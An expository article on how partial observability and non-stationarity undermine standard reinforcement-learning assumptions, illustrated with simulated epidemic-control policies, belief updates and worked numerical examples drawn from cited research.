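# Partial observability and non-stationarity in deployed reinforcement-learning policies

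## What does a reinforcement-learning policy assume about the world?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks the next action based on what the agent has seen. Most of the theory assumes that the agent sees everything that matters and that the rules of its world stay fixed. The first assumption fails under partial observability, when the agent can't see something relevant, and the second fails under non-stationarity, when the rules change gradually or suddenly, possibly while the policy is in use.

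A city government in an epidemic faces both partial observability and non-stationarity. *Knowledge Infused Policy Gradients for Adaptive Pandemic Control* (Roy, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical city whose people live in homes, work in offices and go shopping, and whose government must decide what to close and how much to test. The government cannot test everyone, so it does not know how many people are infected. Events outside its model also affect the epidemic, such as an influx of visitors for a local event or a new medicine that abruptly cuts the death rate.

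The researchers built a simulator of such a city, in which infection spreads according to the standard SIR model, where people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. At each step the agent can lock down or reopen routes, homes, neighbourhoods, shops or workplaces, raise testing by 10%, or do nothing. It is rewarded for fewer deaths or, in one experiment, fewer infections. The economy is accounted for separately, through expert guidelines on which places should stay open. This simplified setup is concrete enough to show what the standard theory assumes.

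### The Markov decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It starts from a set of states and a set of actions. A state s describes the whole situation at one moment, in the city's case who is infected, who is immune and which shops are open. An action a is something the agent can do about it. The transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) gives the expected immediate reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the discounted return

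r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for a policy that maximizes expected return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and one step per day, a death averted a hundred days from now counts for about 37% as much as one averted today. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) also interprets the discount as a 1 − γ chance that the run ends at each step, in which case the expected return equals the expected total of undiscounted rewards.

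The value function V_π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. When π assigns one action to each state, the value function satisfies

V_π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V_π(s′)

which is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. The second term is what lets the method handle delay. Closing shops today may do little for today's deaths and a good deal for next month's, and next month's deaths reach today's decision only through the value of the next state.

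### Three assumptions, and what each forbids in the city

The first assumption is that the agent observes the full state. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that in an MDP, the agent can be very uncertain about what an action will do, but is never uncertain about the current state. In the city, an untested infection violates this assumption. A man who carries the virus without knowing it is part of the state because he will infect others, but the government's figures don't include him. The observation is what the agent actually receives, which here is the count of confirmed cases. The man's infection is a hidden variable, a part of the state that affects what happens next but is missing from the observation.

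The policy also assumes the Markov property, which means that, given the current state and action, nothing further about the past changes the probabilities of the next state and reward. Suppose the city's records list who is infected today but not since when. Last week's list would then help to predict this week's deaths, because people infected ten days ago are at a different stage from people infected yesterday, so a state based only on today's list would violate the Markov property. Modellers usually solve this by enlarging the state. They can add the date of infection or, as Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, join the measurements of several time points into one state.

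How restrictive the Markov assumption is depends on how one defines a state. In *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, Powell (2020) defines it as all the information necessary and sufficient to compute rewards, constraints and transitions. Every properly modelled problem is Markovian under that definition, but Powell adds that every model of a real application is possibly non-Markovian. The two claims are compatible because modellers may not manage to include all the necessary information in the state. The Markov and full-observability assumptions therefore often fail together, since a variable left out of the state is usually one that the agent does not see.

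The third assumption is stationarity. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an MDP as stationary if the distribution of the next state and reward, given the current state and action, stays the same over time. The epidemic can still grow or collapse, but the same infections, open shops and lockdown must give the same probabilities for what happens next in October as in March. A new medicine violates this assumption because the same number of infections now leads to fewer deaths. A festival also violates it because an open shop now brings together more people than the model allows for.

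Both are exogenous shocks, changes that come from outside the modelled system and that the agent's actions did not cause. A shock alters the probabilities of outside events, which is different from an outside event simply occurring. Powell gives the example of a battery operator who learns the new electricity price only after deciding how much to buy. If the model has the right probabilities for that price, its arrival is ordinary randomness.

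Li and colleagues consider stationarity central to most current algorithms, and think it reasonable in video games but doubtful in traffic control, mobile health and infectious disease. During COVID-19, for example, strict lockdowns worked well early on and it was natural to ease them once most people had a vaccine, but waning protection and new variants then made the right policy unclear again. They also note that the best policy can change only if the transition rule or the reward function changes. It stays the same if the mix of states in the data shifts or if the officials who made the recorded decisions change their habits.

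### Why the assumptions are convenient

Together, the assumptions make a memoryless policy sufficient. Such a policy uses only the current observation, which in an MDP is the state itself. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves what it calls the fundamental theorem of MDPs: with finitely many states and actions and a discounted return, some deterministic memoryless policy does at least as well from every starting state as any other policy, including history-based policies, which can also use all past observations and actions.

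The proof starts from the Bellman equation for the best achievable value:

V_opt(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_opt(s′) ]

The equation has exactly one solution, because putting any two guesses for V_opt into the right-hand side gives results whose largest gap is at most γ times the original. Suppose a policy with a long memory is in state s. The reward and the next state still depend only on s and the action it picks, so its expected reward now plus the expected discounted V_opt of the next state cannot exceed the maximum over actions, which is V_opt(s). The same holds at every later step, and discounting shrinks the remainder towards zero, so the policy's expected total discounted reward cannot exceed V_opt(s) either. A policy that picks a maximising action using only the current state achieves V_opt, so remembering earlier states cannot improve on it.

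The agent must know the state s to look up the maximising action. The Markov property lets the calculation leave out the past, and stationarity lets the same equation apply at every time.

The theorem greatly narrows the search for a policy. If the city is reduced to ten states and three actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic memoryless policies. A history-based policy must specify what to do after every possible past, and after thirty steps there are about 2 × 10⁴⁵ of those. Grand-Clément adds that history-based policies can be hard to store and deploy, and that randomised policies can be hard to justify to practitioners, for example in healthcare. Training methods use the theorem directly. Q-learning, one of the most popular, estimates the value of each action in each state and then takes the action with the highest estimate.

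*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, credits the result to Richard Bellman in 1957, while Kaelbling and colleagues credit Ronald Howard. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives it for finitely many actions and discrete states, which need not be finite in number. The result does require an open-ended horizon. If the run has a fixed last day, the best action generally depends on how many days remain, even if the rules stay the same. For example, a government that counted only the deaths in a fixed thirty-day period would have little reason, on day 29, to prevent an infection that kills in its third week.

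### When the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, has the same states, actions, transitions and rewards as an MDP, but the agent can't observe the state directly. After each action a, it receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a), where s′ is the state it has just reached. In the city, o might be the day's confirmed cases and hospital admissions. A memoryless policy must act on o alone, so it treats two days with the same counts alike, even if one falls early in a wave and the other near its end. The theorem doesn't cover such a policy, because the rule it guarantees acts on the true state.

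A history-based policy can do better by keeping a belief, the probability distribution over the true state given everything observed and done so far. Kaelbling and colleagues derive the update from Bayes' rule. If b(s) is the old belief, then after action a and observation o the new one is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum predicts where the state has moved, the factor in front weights each candidate state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

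In an example with made-up numbers, the outbreak is either contained or spreading, and the government initially puts the probability of spreading at 30%. If the shops stay open for a week, a contained outbreak starts to spread with probability 20%, and a spreading one keeps spreading with probability 90%. Before any new test results, the government's belief that the outbreak is spreading therefore rises to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 41%. Confirmed cases rise in 80% of weeks when the outbreak is spreading and 30% of weeks when it is contained, so seeing a rise increases the belief to about 65%. If wider testing changed those two figures to 95% and 10%, the same rise in cases would increase the belief to about 87%.

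Raising testing has value even if it cures nobody, because it gathers information. A POMDP has no separate category for actions that gather information, so the agent calculates the value of testing in the same way as the value of a lockdown. This calculation needs the whole probability distribution over states, not just the most probable state, since a government that is 51% sure of the state may have good reason to act differently from one that is 99% sure.

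The belief is also a sufficient statistic: once the agent has computed it correctly, no further detail from the past would improve its decisions. The sequence of beliefs has the Markov property, even though the sequence of observations may not, so one can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. This MDP has infinitely many states. Powell counts the belief itself as part of the state.

All this requires the agent to have the right P and O for the formula. When nobody can supply them, designers give the policy another form of memory, such as a recurrent network, which carries a learned summary from step to step, or a context window, which holds the recent past verbatim. Roy and colleagues feed their city policy a weighted sum of earlier counts, giving more weight to counts closer to the latest one.

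### When the rules change

The standard way to model changing rules is to index them by time. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a non-stationary MDP as one with a transition rule P_t and a reward function R_t for each decision time t. This definition doesn't specify how P_t changes. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) keeps the rules constant between change times and lets them jump at each one. Each period between jumps is a regime, and the arrival of a new medicine would start a new one. Lecarpentier and Rachelson instead let the rules change continuously and limit how far they can move per unit of time, which suits immunity that wanes over months.

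Adding the date to the state makes the problem stationary in theory, because "October with these infections" becomes a different state from "March with these infections". Lecarpentier and Rachelson explain why this helps less in practice. An agent can try different actions on the same date in a simulator that replays the same autumn a thousand times, but a real city goes through each date once, and its government cannot collect experience of next month in advance.

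When the environment changes over time, the best policy generally depends on the date. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, one action leads to a rewarding state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, and everything else is equal. The first action is best when p is above one half, and the second when it is below. Grand-Clément keeps p fixed, but if p drifts across one half, the best action changes, and no policy that ignores both the date and the past is optimal throughout.

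Modelling the city requires both extensions. *Breaking Feedback-Blindness* (2026) defines a non-stationary POMDP, in which the state is hidden and the transitions, rewards and observation rule can all change over time. The policy can use the history of observations, actions and rewards. The observation rule changes if, for example, people start testing themselves at home and stop reporting the results. The same number of infections then produces fewer confirmed cases, although the virus has not changed. Partial observability and non-stationarity are hard to tell apart from the city's data, because a hidden variable can make fixed rules appear to change.

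### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

How a policy handles any of this depends partly on whether it keeps training once it is in use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, use "train-then-fix" for the common practice of training a policy, usually in simulation or on recorded data, and then freezing it. Their examples include AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, a type of experimental fusion reactor. A learning deployment keeps updating the policy from the rewards it collects in use. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, works this way, and its developers have the data for the next update one and a half to two hours after releasing a version. Periodic retraining lies in between, because the policy changes, but usually when people decide it should.

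A frozen policy can still have memory. With a recurrent network or a context window, it can respond to last week's case counts while its parameters stay as training left them. The boundary between a frozen policy and a learning agent depends partly on how the agent is described. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as any function from histories to action probabilities, so a learning agent is also a history-based policy. The paper recovers the distinction by first fixing a set of base policies, such as all the settings of a given neural network's weights. A learning rule picks one of these policies after each new piece of experience, and an agent keeps learning if it never settles on one. In the city, a frozen policy is one whose weights stay the same from the day the government starts to use it, whatever the epidemic does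 afterwards.

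## How do hidden variables and outside shocks make a decision problem non-stationary?

A hidden variable can make fixed rules appear to change. Suppose the state has a visible part x, such as confirmed cases and open shops, and a hidden part z, such as untested infections or an unidentified variant, and that the full rule P(x′, z′ | x, z, a) never changes. Summing this rule over z′ gives P(x′ | x, z, a), the probability of the next visible part given the full current state and the action a.

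### Averaging over the hidden part

The government does not know z, so any rule it estimates from its own data is an average over z. Imagine many runs of the same epidemic under the same policy. Among the runs that show x at time t, let b_t(z | x) be the share in which the hidden part is z. The law of total probability then gives

P_t(x′ | x, a) = Σ_z P(x′ | x, z, a) b_t(z | x)

Only the second factor on the right has a time index. When it changes, the visible rule on the left can change too. Expected rewards are averaged in the same way, so they can also drift.

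The formula holds for a memoryless policy that acts on x alone. If officials also act on last month's figures or on private knowledge, their choice of a carries information about z, and the average must use b_t(z | x, a) instead. b_t is cruder than the agent's belief because it uses only the date and the current x.

In a made-up example, the probability of a bad week, when hospitals overflow, is 0.1 in hidden regime 0 and 0.6 in hidden regime 1. When the chance of regime 1 is 0.1, the probability of a bad week for an observer who can't see the regime is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. When that chance reaches 0.8, the probability rises to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50. A precaution that prevents the bad week and costs 40% as much as one is therefore worth taking at 0.50 but not at 0.15.

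A fixed law can produce this rise. Suppose regime 0 has a 20% chance each week of switching to regime 1, which is permanent. The chance of being in regime 1 then climbs from 0.1 to about 0.81 in seven weeks. The chance of a bad week stays at 0.1 in regime 0 and 0.6 in regime 1, and the switching chance stays at 20%. But someone who had only the visible records would conclude that bad weeks had become more than three times as common.

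A hidden variable doesn't always make a decision problem non-stationary. If the two regimes switch back and forth at equal rates, the chance of being in regime 1 settles at one half and the visible probability of a bad week settles at 0.35. The share of bad weeks across many cities then stays constant. But if switches are rare, a single city will have long stretches with few bad weeks and long stretches with many. To its government the problem will still look non-stationary, and the number of bad weeks last month will still help predict the number next month.

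The policy also affects b_t, because its actions help determine which hidden states come next. For the same case count, there are fewer untested infections after a long lockdown than after a period with shops open. A government can therefore change the visible rules by changing its policy, without any outside event.

Outside shocks can enter through either factor. If infected visitors arrive for a festival, b_t jumps, because the same case count now goes with more untested infections. A new medicine changes P(x′ | x, z, a). Adding a variable to z for whether doctors are using the medicine makes the full rule fixed again, but modellers can do this only for events they have thought of.

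### When the measuring changes

The hidden state can include the share of infections that testing detects. Suppose infections fall from 1,000 to 900 while wider testing raises that share from 10% to 50%. Confirmed cases rise from 100 to 450, so a policy that treats confirmed cases as total infections tightens restrictions while the epidemic is receding. Correcting for under-detection with the old 10% rate makes the estimate worse, because 450 cases would then imply 4,500 infections, five times the true number.

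The opposite error is probably more dangerous. If reduced testing lowers the detection rate from 50% to 10% while infections grow from 900 to 1,000, detected cases fall from 450 to 100. The same policy then reopens the city while the epidemic is growing.

A POMDP can handle a change in how cases are measured if its observation rule includes the cause. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which the data depend on both the true state of the epidemic and the government's previous action. A government that expands testing would then expect more confirmed cases per infection. The paper warns that a shift in a measured signal may come from surveillance or behaviour, with no change in transmission. The government knows about its own testing campaign, but it may not know that people have started to test themselves at home. In that case, the detection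 rate is a hidden variable that it has to infer from other data, such as hospital admissions.

Reported data can be heavily distorted. Memon and colleagues cite a national study in Kenya in which 12% of people reported not wearing masks, while direct observation found that nearly 90% were not complying. In their own simulation, people misreport masking and vaccination, so the health authority overestimates compliance and intervenes too weakly or too late. All runs start with the same level of transmission, but the reproduction number (how many people each infected person infects on average) takes longer to fall below one in runs with more misreporting. Official counts also change after publication. Reports of influenza-like illness in Latin America take several weeks to reach their final values, and longer in some countries than in others, so the latest figures follow a different observation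 rule from older ones in the same table.

These are illustrations, and Memon and colleagues describe their case studies as intentionally minimal. Their largest experiment covers all 50 US states and uses one language model, fine-tuned on COVID-19 data, to predict hospitalisations and others to propose restrictions. Over six simulated weeks, the proposals reduced predicted hospitalisations by 39% to 49%, compared with 37% for the restrictions the states actually used. The experiment did not test what happens when the observation rule shifts.

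### Turning changing rules back into a hidden state

Conversely, if a hidden regime drives the changes and the regime itself follows a fixed law, adding the regime to the state gives a stationary POMDP.

The standard version is the hidden-mode MDP, which *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) credits to Choi and colleagues (1999). It has a small number of modes, each an ordinary MDP representing a regime that can recur, and exactly one is active at a time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020), the modes have the same states and actions but differ in their transition probabilities and rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which the modes follow a Markov chain that the agent can't observe. Its example is autonomous driving,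 where congestion, weather and road closures change the best decision.

Let m be the current mode, P_m its transition rule, and q(m′ | m) the probability that mode m′ follows mode m. The enlarged state is the pair (s, m), with the transition rule

P((s′, m′) | (s, m), a) = q(m′ | m) P_m(s′ | s, a)

and the agent observes only s′. Nothing in this rule depends on the date. The agent can keep a belief b(m) over the modes and update it after each step:

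b′(m′) = Σ_m q(m′ | m) P_m(s′ | s, a) b(m) / Pr(s′ | s, b, a)

The agent gives more weight to modes that made the observed step likely, then uses q to account for a possible switch before the next step. If the agent also sees its rewards, it can use them as evidence about the mode. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) notes that every hidden-mode MDP has an equivalent POMDP, so hidden-mode MDPs are a restricted kind of POMDP.

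With the earlier numbers, suppose the regime never switches and the government starts with a belief of 0.1 that it is in regime 1. After one bad week the belief is 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.15 = 0.4, and after a second it is 0.8. The probability it assigns to the next week being bad rises from 0.15 to 0.30 to 0.50. These are the same figures as before, but here only the government's information has changed. Under the reduction, the government should take the precaution after the second bad week, which a policy can't do if it doesn't remember the previous week's outcome.

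Several related models make different assumptions about the hidden part:

- **Hidden-semi-Markov-mode MDPs** let each mode last for a random time drawn from its own distribution. In a hidden-mode MDP a switch is possible at every step, so with a 5% weekly chance of switching, a regime lasts 20 weeks on average but its single most likely length is one week. That suits few real regimes. The semi-Markov version is still a POMDP once the state includes how long the mode has lasted.
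- **Hidden-parameter MDPs** allow a continuous hidden variable, such as how contagious a virus is. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) credits them to Doshi-Velez and Konidaris in 2016. It adds that methods based on these models have focused on changes that the agent's past actions do not influence. A POMDP has no such restriction, because q can depend on the action.
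- **Contextual MDPs** use a context to pick out which MDP applies. In *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019), the context comes from a finite set and the controller can't see it. If the environment alternates between A and B, a method that restarts its estimates at every change relearns A each time it returns, so the paper's method keeps what it has learned about each context. To carry a belief across a change, the model also needs a rule for how one context follows another.

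In Powell's continuous example, a health agency samples a population to estimate the share with flu. The agency's belief is a normal distribution, whose precision is one divided by its variance. When a new sample arrives, the updated estimate is the average of the old estimate and the sample, weighted by their precisions. If the old estimate is 4%, the sample gives 7%, and the sample is twice as precise, the new estimate is (4 + 2 × 7) / 3 = 6%.

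Powell then lets the true share drift up or down at an unknown constant rate. The agency keeps a second belief about that rate and updates it from the differences between successive samples. An analyst who assumed a constant share would think the rules were changing, but Powell treats the trend as one more unknown number to estimate. In a further version, the agency also vaccinates people, which lowers the true share, so the updated estimate has to account for the expected effect of the vaccinations.

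### Shocks that the model does not contain

The reduction needs a list of possible regimes and a probability for each. Bayes' rule can only move probability among those regimes, and any regime that starts with probability zero stays at zero.

Suppose a new variant makes nine weeks in ten bad, while the government's model still contains only regime 0 and regime 1. After ten weeks with nine bad ones, a government that initially gave regime 1 a probability of 0.1 is more than 99.999% sure that it is in regime 1. It therefore expects six bad weeks in the next ten, although the new variant produces nine on average. The government is nearly certain because regime 1 fits the data much better than regime 0, even though neither regime describes the new variant correctly.

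A broader model helps in this case. If the hidden parameter could take any value between 0 and 1, the government could learn that bad weeks now have a probability of 0.9. It would still miss a shock that changes something else, such as a variant that existing tests fail to detect. A catch-all regime labelled "something new" has a similar problem, because the update needs the probability of each observation under that regime, and nobody can supply it for an event nobody has described.

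Powell makes a related point with a deliberately flawed model. In the true flu process, infections depend on their level 24 periods earlier and on cold weather. The agency's model predicts the next count from the last three counts and recent vaccinations, omitting temperature and the long lag. The model may fit well enough that the agency cannot reject it with its data, but updating the coefficients will not add the missing terms. Powell adds that the controller of a real system may not know the transition function, which it needs to update its beliefs.

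Even with a correct model, the exact calculation can require too much computation, because it sums repeatedly over all hidden states for every action and possible observation. Powell notes that small problems can easily have 10,000 states and regards the exact equations as hopeless at that size. This is another reason to use a learned memory or approximate the belief.

Human experts can sometimes supply information the model lacks. Roy and colleagues tested this in their simulated city by injecting events in which some residents broke their usual routine, for example by going to a rally instead of to work. Experts could then give the policy new rules while it was learning. The researchers measured how often the policy's action agreed with the right action for the simulator's true state. All the versions they tried recovered to at least 75% agreement, some three times as fast as others. They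 also warned that new rules may do more harm than good if the event passes quickly, because an action taken today affects every later state. Experts must therefore judge how long an event will last as well as what has happened.

### Controlling a simulated epidemic with incomplete data

Simulations let researchers compare what a government sees with what is true. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation, built with epidemiologists, of a town of 1,000 people who move between homes, schools, shops and hospitals every hour. Tests can give false positives and false negatives. At the end of each day, the government receives summary test results and the number of people in hospital, and it can move up or down one of five stages of restrictions or stay at the current one.

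In a run with no restrictions, everyone catches the virus, and infections peak around day 25. The government's figures are too low and lag behind the true ones. Even testing everyone every day does not fully solve this, because false negatives sometimes let the infection keep spreading slowly.

The reward penalises strict lockdown stages and critically ill patients beyond the hospital's ten beds. If there are 15 critically ill patients, the day's penalty is 0.2, twice the penalty for the strictest lockdown. The government can see these patients because the simulator assumes they have all tested positive, but by then the infections that caused the overload are well in the past.

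Kompella and colleagues trained the policy with two neural networks, an actor that picks the action and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Only the actor is needed after training, so they gave the critic the true infection numbers and the actor only the government's figures. This gives the actor more accurate feedback during training, but in use it still has to act on the noisy data, and it has no recurrent memory in which to build up a belief.

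Across 30 random starting conditions, the learned policy beat the best hand-written rule on every measure. That rule imposed the strictest stage once ten people were infected, held it for 30 days and then eased by one stage every ten days. The learned policy briefly switched back and forth between the two strictest stages around day 40, but it performed well when the researchers let it act only every three days, and only slightly worse when it acted weekly. It also transferred to a town of 10,000.

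This is decent evidence that a policy can cope with late and noisy data when the rules are fixed, but it doesn't show how the policy would handle outside shocks, because the researchers trained and tested it in the same simulator and assumed constant survival rates and no vaccine. They also cautioned that anyone using it for real decisions would first have to calibrate it to the community concerned.

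#### Using past counts

The weighted sum of earlier counts in the city policy of Roy and colleagues is a simple memory. For each count that the policy uses, such as the number of people living near an open shop, the method computes

λ_T = μ_T + Σ_t w_t K(λ_t, λ_{T−1}), with K(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²)

where the sum runs over all earlier steps, μ_T is a base level and w_t is a weight. The function K equals 1 for an exact match with the latest count, 0.37 for a difference of one and 0.02 for a difference of two.

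Without this aggregation, the policy made the right choice about 10% less often on average, whether it had trained on 20, 50 or 100 simulated runs. Memory therefore helped, but expert rules helped more. After 20 runs, policies with one form of expert rules made the right choice in 80% of cases, compared with 40% for policies without any.

The sum summarizes the past but is not a belief, because it contains no probabilities over the true number of infections. It also compares counts by size, so if confirmed cases jump from 100 to 450 because of wider testing, and the counts enter unscaled, K gives the earlier weeks almost no weight. The policy then loses the history that might have shown the jump to be suspicious.

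*Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (Wan, Zhang and Song, 2020) uses an explicit model to correct for the delay in confirming cases. The number of people who are infectious now drives the epidemic, but policymakers usually have only a running total of confirmed cases. The method estimates the number of infectious people from the cases confirmed over the following days. Those cases aren't yet known when a decision is made, so the method starts from the last period it can reconstruct and simulates forward to the present.

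At each decision they also re-estimate how fast the virus spreads under each level of restrictions, pooling data from similar regions. This resembles a hidden-parameter model, which treats the infection rates as unknown constants. This works well for unknown rates that stay fixed. If a new variant changed the rates, though, an estimate that treats them as constant would mix data from before and after the change.

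#### How much do delay and under-reporting matter?

Beregi and Parag (2024), in *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time using noisy infection data*, measured how much poor data worsens epidemic control. At each review, usually weekly, their algorithm simulates how the epidemic would unfold under no restrictions, under social distancing and under full lockdown, then picks the option with the lowest expected penalty. The penalty counts both the restrictions and any departure from a target number of infections. This method, called model predictive control, plans afresh at each review and involves no trained policy, so it helps to separate the effect of the data from the effect of imperfect training.

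They compared it with two simpler strategies. One imposed a lockdown when reported cases rose above a threshold and lifted it when they fell below another. The other alternated 45 days of lockdown with 9 days without restrictions, regardless of the data. They simulated 1,000 epidemics for each setting, with the speed of spread based on estimates for COVID-19.

With perfect data, the planning algorithm kept infections near the target. Reporting delays worsened control the most, and in some runs infections peaked at 100 times the target. Once the average delay reached about 10.5 to 14 days, depending on how much it varied, the fixed cycle could keep peaks lower than the planning algorithm did, although the cycle's restrictions cost more. Variable delays were less harmful than constant ones with the same average, because some reports arrived early and gave the algorithm recent information.

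Under-reporting was less damaging, but here variability made things worse. A steady reported share makes the case curve smaller than the infection curve without changing its shape, but when the share fluctuates, the algorithm can respond to a fluctuation as if the epidemic had changed. The fixed cycle could do better than planning when few infections were reported and the share varied a lot.

Infections also overshot the target by more when the disease spread faster. With an average delay of 10.5 days and only about 25% to 30% of infections reported, COVID-19 infections overshot the target about fivefold with weekly reviews and about tenfold with fortnightly ones. For Ebola, which takes about 15 days to pass from one person to the next, compared with 6.5 for COVID-19, the overshoots were about threefold and fourfold. For each disease, the algorithm used lockdown, distancing and no restrictions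 in similar proportions under both schedules. Beregi and Parag therefore attribute the worse results of fortnightly reviews to bad timing, and recommend prioritising faster surveillance.

They deliberately did not correct reported cases for delay or under-reporting, so the limits they found apply to a controller that uses the raw counts. A controller that inferred the true infections, as Wan and colleagues try to do, might tolerate worse data. The fixed cycle also requires more knowledge than it seems to, because its designers must know the disease and the effect of a lockdown precisely enough to choose 45 and 9 days.

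The average reporting rate also stayed constant within each simulation. The experiments therefore cover a hidden state with a fixed observation rule, but not the jump from 10% to 50% detection. Beregi and Parag simulated one outside shock, a variant that raised the number of people each case would infect without restrictions from 3.5 to 4.5. The algorithm kept the epidemic under control because it re-estimates transmission from the data and because a lockdown, the strictest available action, cuts transmission by 80%, which brought the number down to 0.9. If the variant had raised the unrestricted number above 5, the epidemic would have kept growing even under lockdown, regardless of how good the data were.

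Yu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic epidemic control with continual learning via mass testing*, treat data quality as part of the decision. In their model, a government divides limited resources between controlling the epidemic and mass testing. The state is only partly visible, and the rules of the epidemic change over time. The method first trains neural networks on existing data, then keeps adjusting them as test results arrive. In numerical experiments with different levels of observability and patterns of change, Yu and colleagues report that it made better and more robust decisions than existing methods and was better at recovering the epidemic's underlying parameters. More testing can help the government tell a change in the epidemic from a change in what it observes, but it uses resources that could have gone to control.

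## What goes wrong when a policy is trained as if it could see everything?

The planning algorithm that Beregi and Parag tested treated reported cases as if they were infections. People who train policies often make the same simplification. They give the observation to a training method built for MDPs, which treats it as the state. Sometimes this does little harm. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems. But when the simplification does cause a failure, more of the same training usually doesn't help, because the training problem differs from the one the policy will face.

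### Two states that look alike

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) presents a problem with two actions, A and B, and two states that the agent can't tell apart. Choosing B in state 1 or A in state 2 earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state. Choosing A in state 1 or B in state 2 earns −R and leaves the agent where it is.

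An agent that could see the state would earn R at every step. A deterministic memoryless policy always receives the same observation, so it always takes the same action. If that action is A and the agent is lucky enough to start in state 2, it earns R once, moves to state 1 and then loses R at every step for ever. A policy that flips a coin between A and B averages zero per step in either state. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are:

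| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Sees the state | 100 |
| Alternates between A and B | 98 at worst |
| Flips a coin | 0 on average |
| Always takes the same action | −98 at best |

The agent can alternate between actions only if it remembers its last one. In this problem, unlike in an MDP, choosing actions by coin flip outperforms every deterministic memoryless policy, and a policy with a very small memory outperforms the coin flip.

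Confusing just two states causes a loss of 198 in this example, and the loss grows in proportion to R. Therefore, Singh and colleagues reject the hope that performance will fall gradually as more of the state becomes hidden. The example is extreme because the wrong action also traps the agent in the state where that action is wrong. An epidemic progresses whatever the government does, so a city that reopens too early in a wave won't stay at that point. But it may well repeat the error in the next wave if its policy sees only the day's case count.

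Grand-Clément observes that randomised policies are hard to justify in healthcare. This matters little in an MDP, where a hospital can use a deterministic policy without losing reward. When states are hidden, however, a hospital that insists on a deterministic memoryless policy may lose a lot of reward.

Hidden states can also make it unclear which policy counts as best. Singh and colleagues give an example in which no memoryless policy maximises the value of every observation at once. The agent has only one choice to make, and making one action more likely raises the value of one observation but lowers the value of another. They recommend comparing policies by their average reward per step, which avoids deciding how much each observation should count. Finding the best memoryless policy is still hard. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that the problem is NP-hard,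 so no known method is fast on all such problems.

Hidden states also distort training. In an MDP, Q-learning converges to the same action values however the agent behaves while learning, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues prove that with hidden states the values depend on that behaviour. Suppose the agent in the two-state problem picks A 90% of the time while learning. It then spends 90% of its time in state 1, so the average reward is 0.9 × (−R) + 0.1 × R = −0.8R for A and +0.8R for B. B therefore gets the higher estimated value. If the agent had mostly picked B, A would have got the higher value. In both cases, if the agent then stops learning and always takes the action with the higher value, it soon loses R at every step.

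Q-learning has a further problem because it updates the value of one observation from the estimated value of the next. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler method of the same kind, TD(0), which estimates the value of a fixed policy. In their example, two starting points lead to the same ambiguous observation, but only one reliably leads to a reward a step later. TD(0) assigns both starting points the same value, although averaging the total rewards of complete runs would reveal the difference.

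### Controls that may work in reverse

A reversed control creates a similar conflict in a more realistic setting. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares it to borrowing a laptop whose trackpad scrolls in the opposite direction. In the paper's experiments, the hidden variable is a context, such as the wiring of a motor, that stays fixed during each run.

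They prove a limit on what a memoryless policy can achieve if it does not know the context. Suppose the wiring is normal or reversed with equal probability. Let J₊(π) be the return of policy π with normal wiring and J₋(π) its return with reversed wiring. Let −π be the mirror-image policy, which takes the opposite of each action that π would take. Running π with reversed wiring has the same effect as running −π with normal wiring, so J₋(π) = J₊(−π). If no policy and its mirror image can together score more than 2Δ with normal wiring, then

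½ [J₊(π) + J₋(π)] = ½ [J₊(π) + J₊(−π)] ≤ Δ

for every memoryless policy that doesn't know the wiring. Since the average is at most Δ, the return must be Δ or less with at least one of the two wirings. For example, if a policy and its mirror image can score at most 100 between them, no such policy can average more than 50, even if a policy that knew the wiring could score 100 every time.

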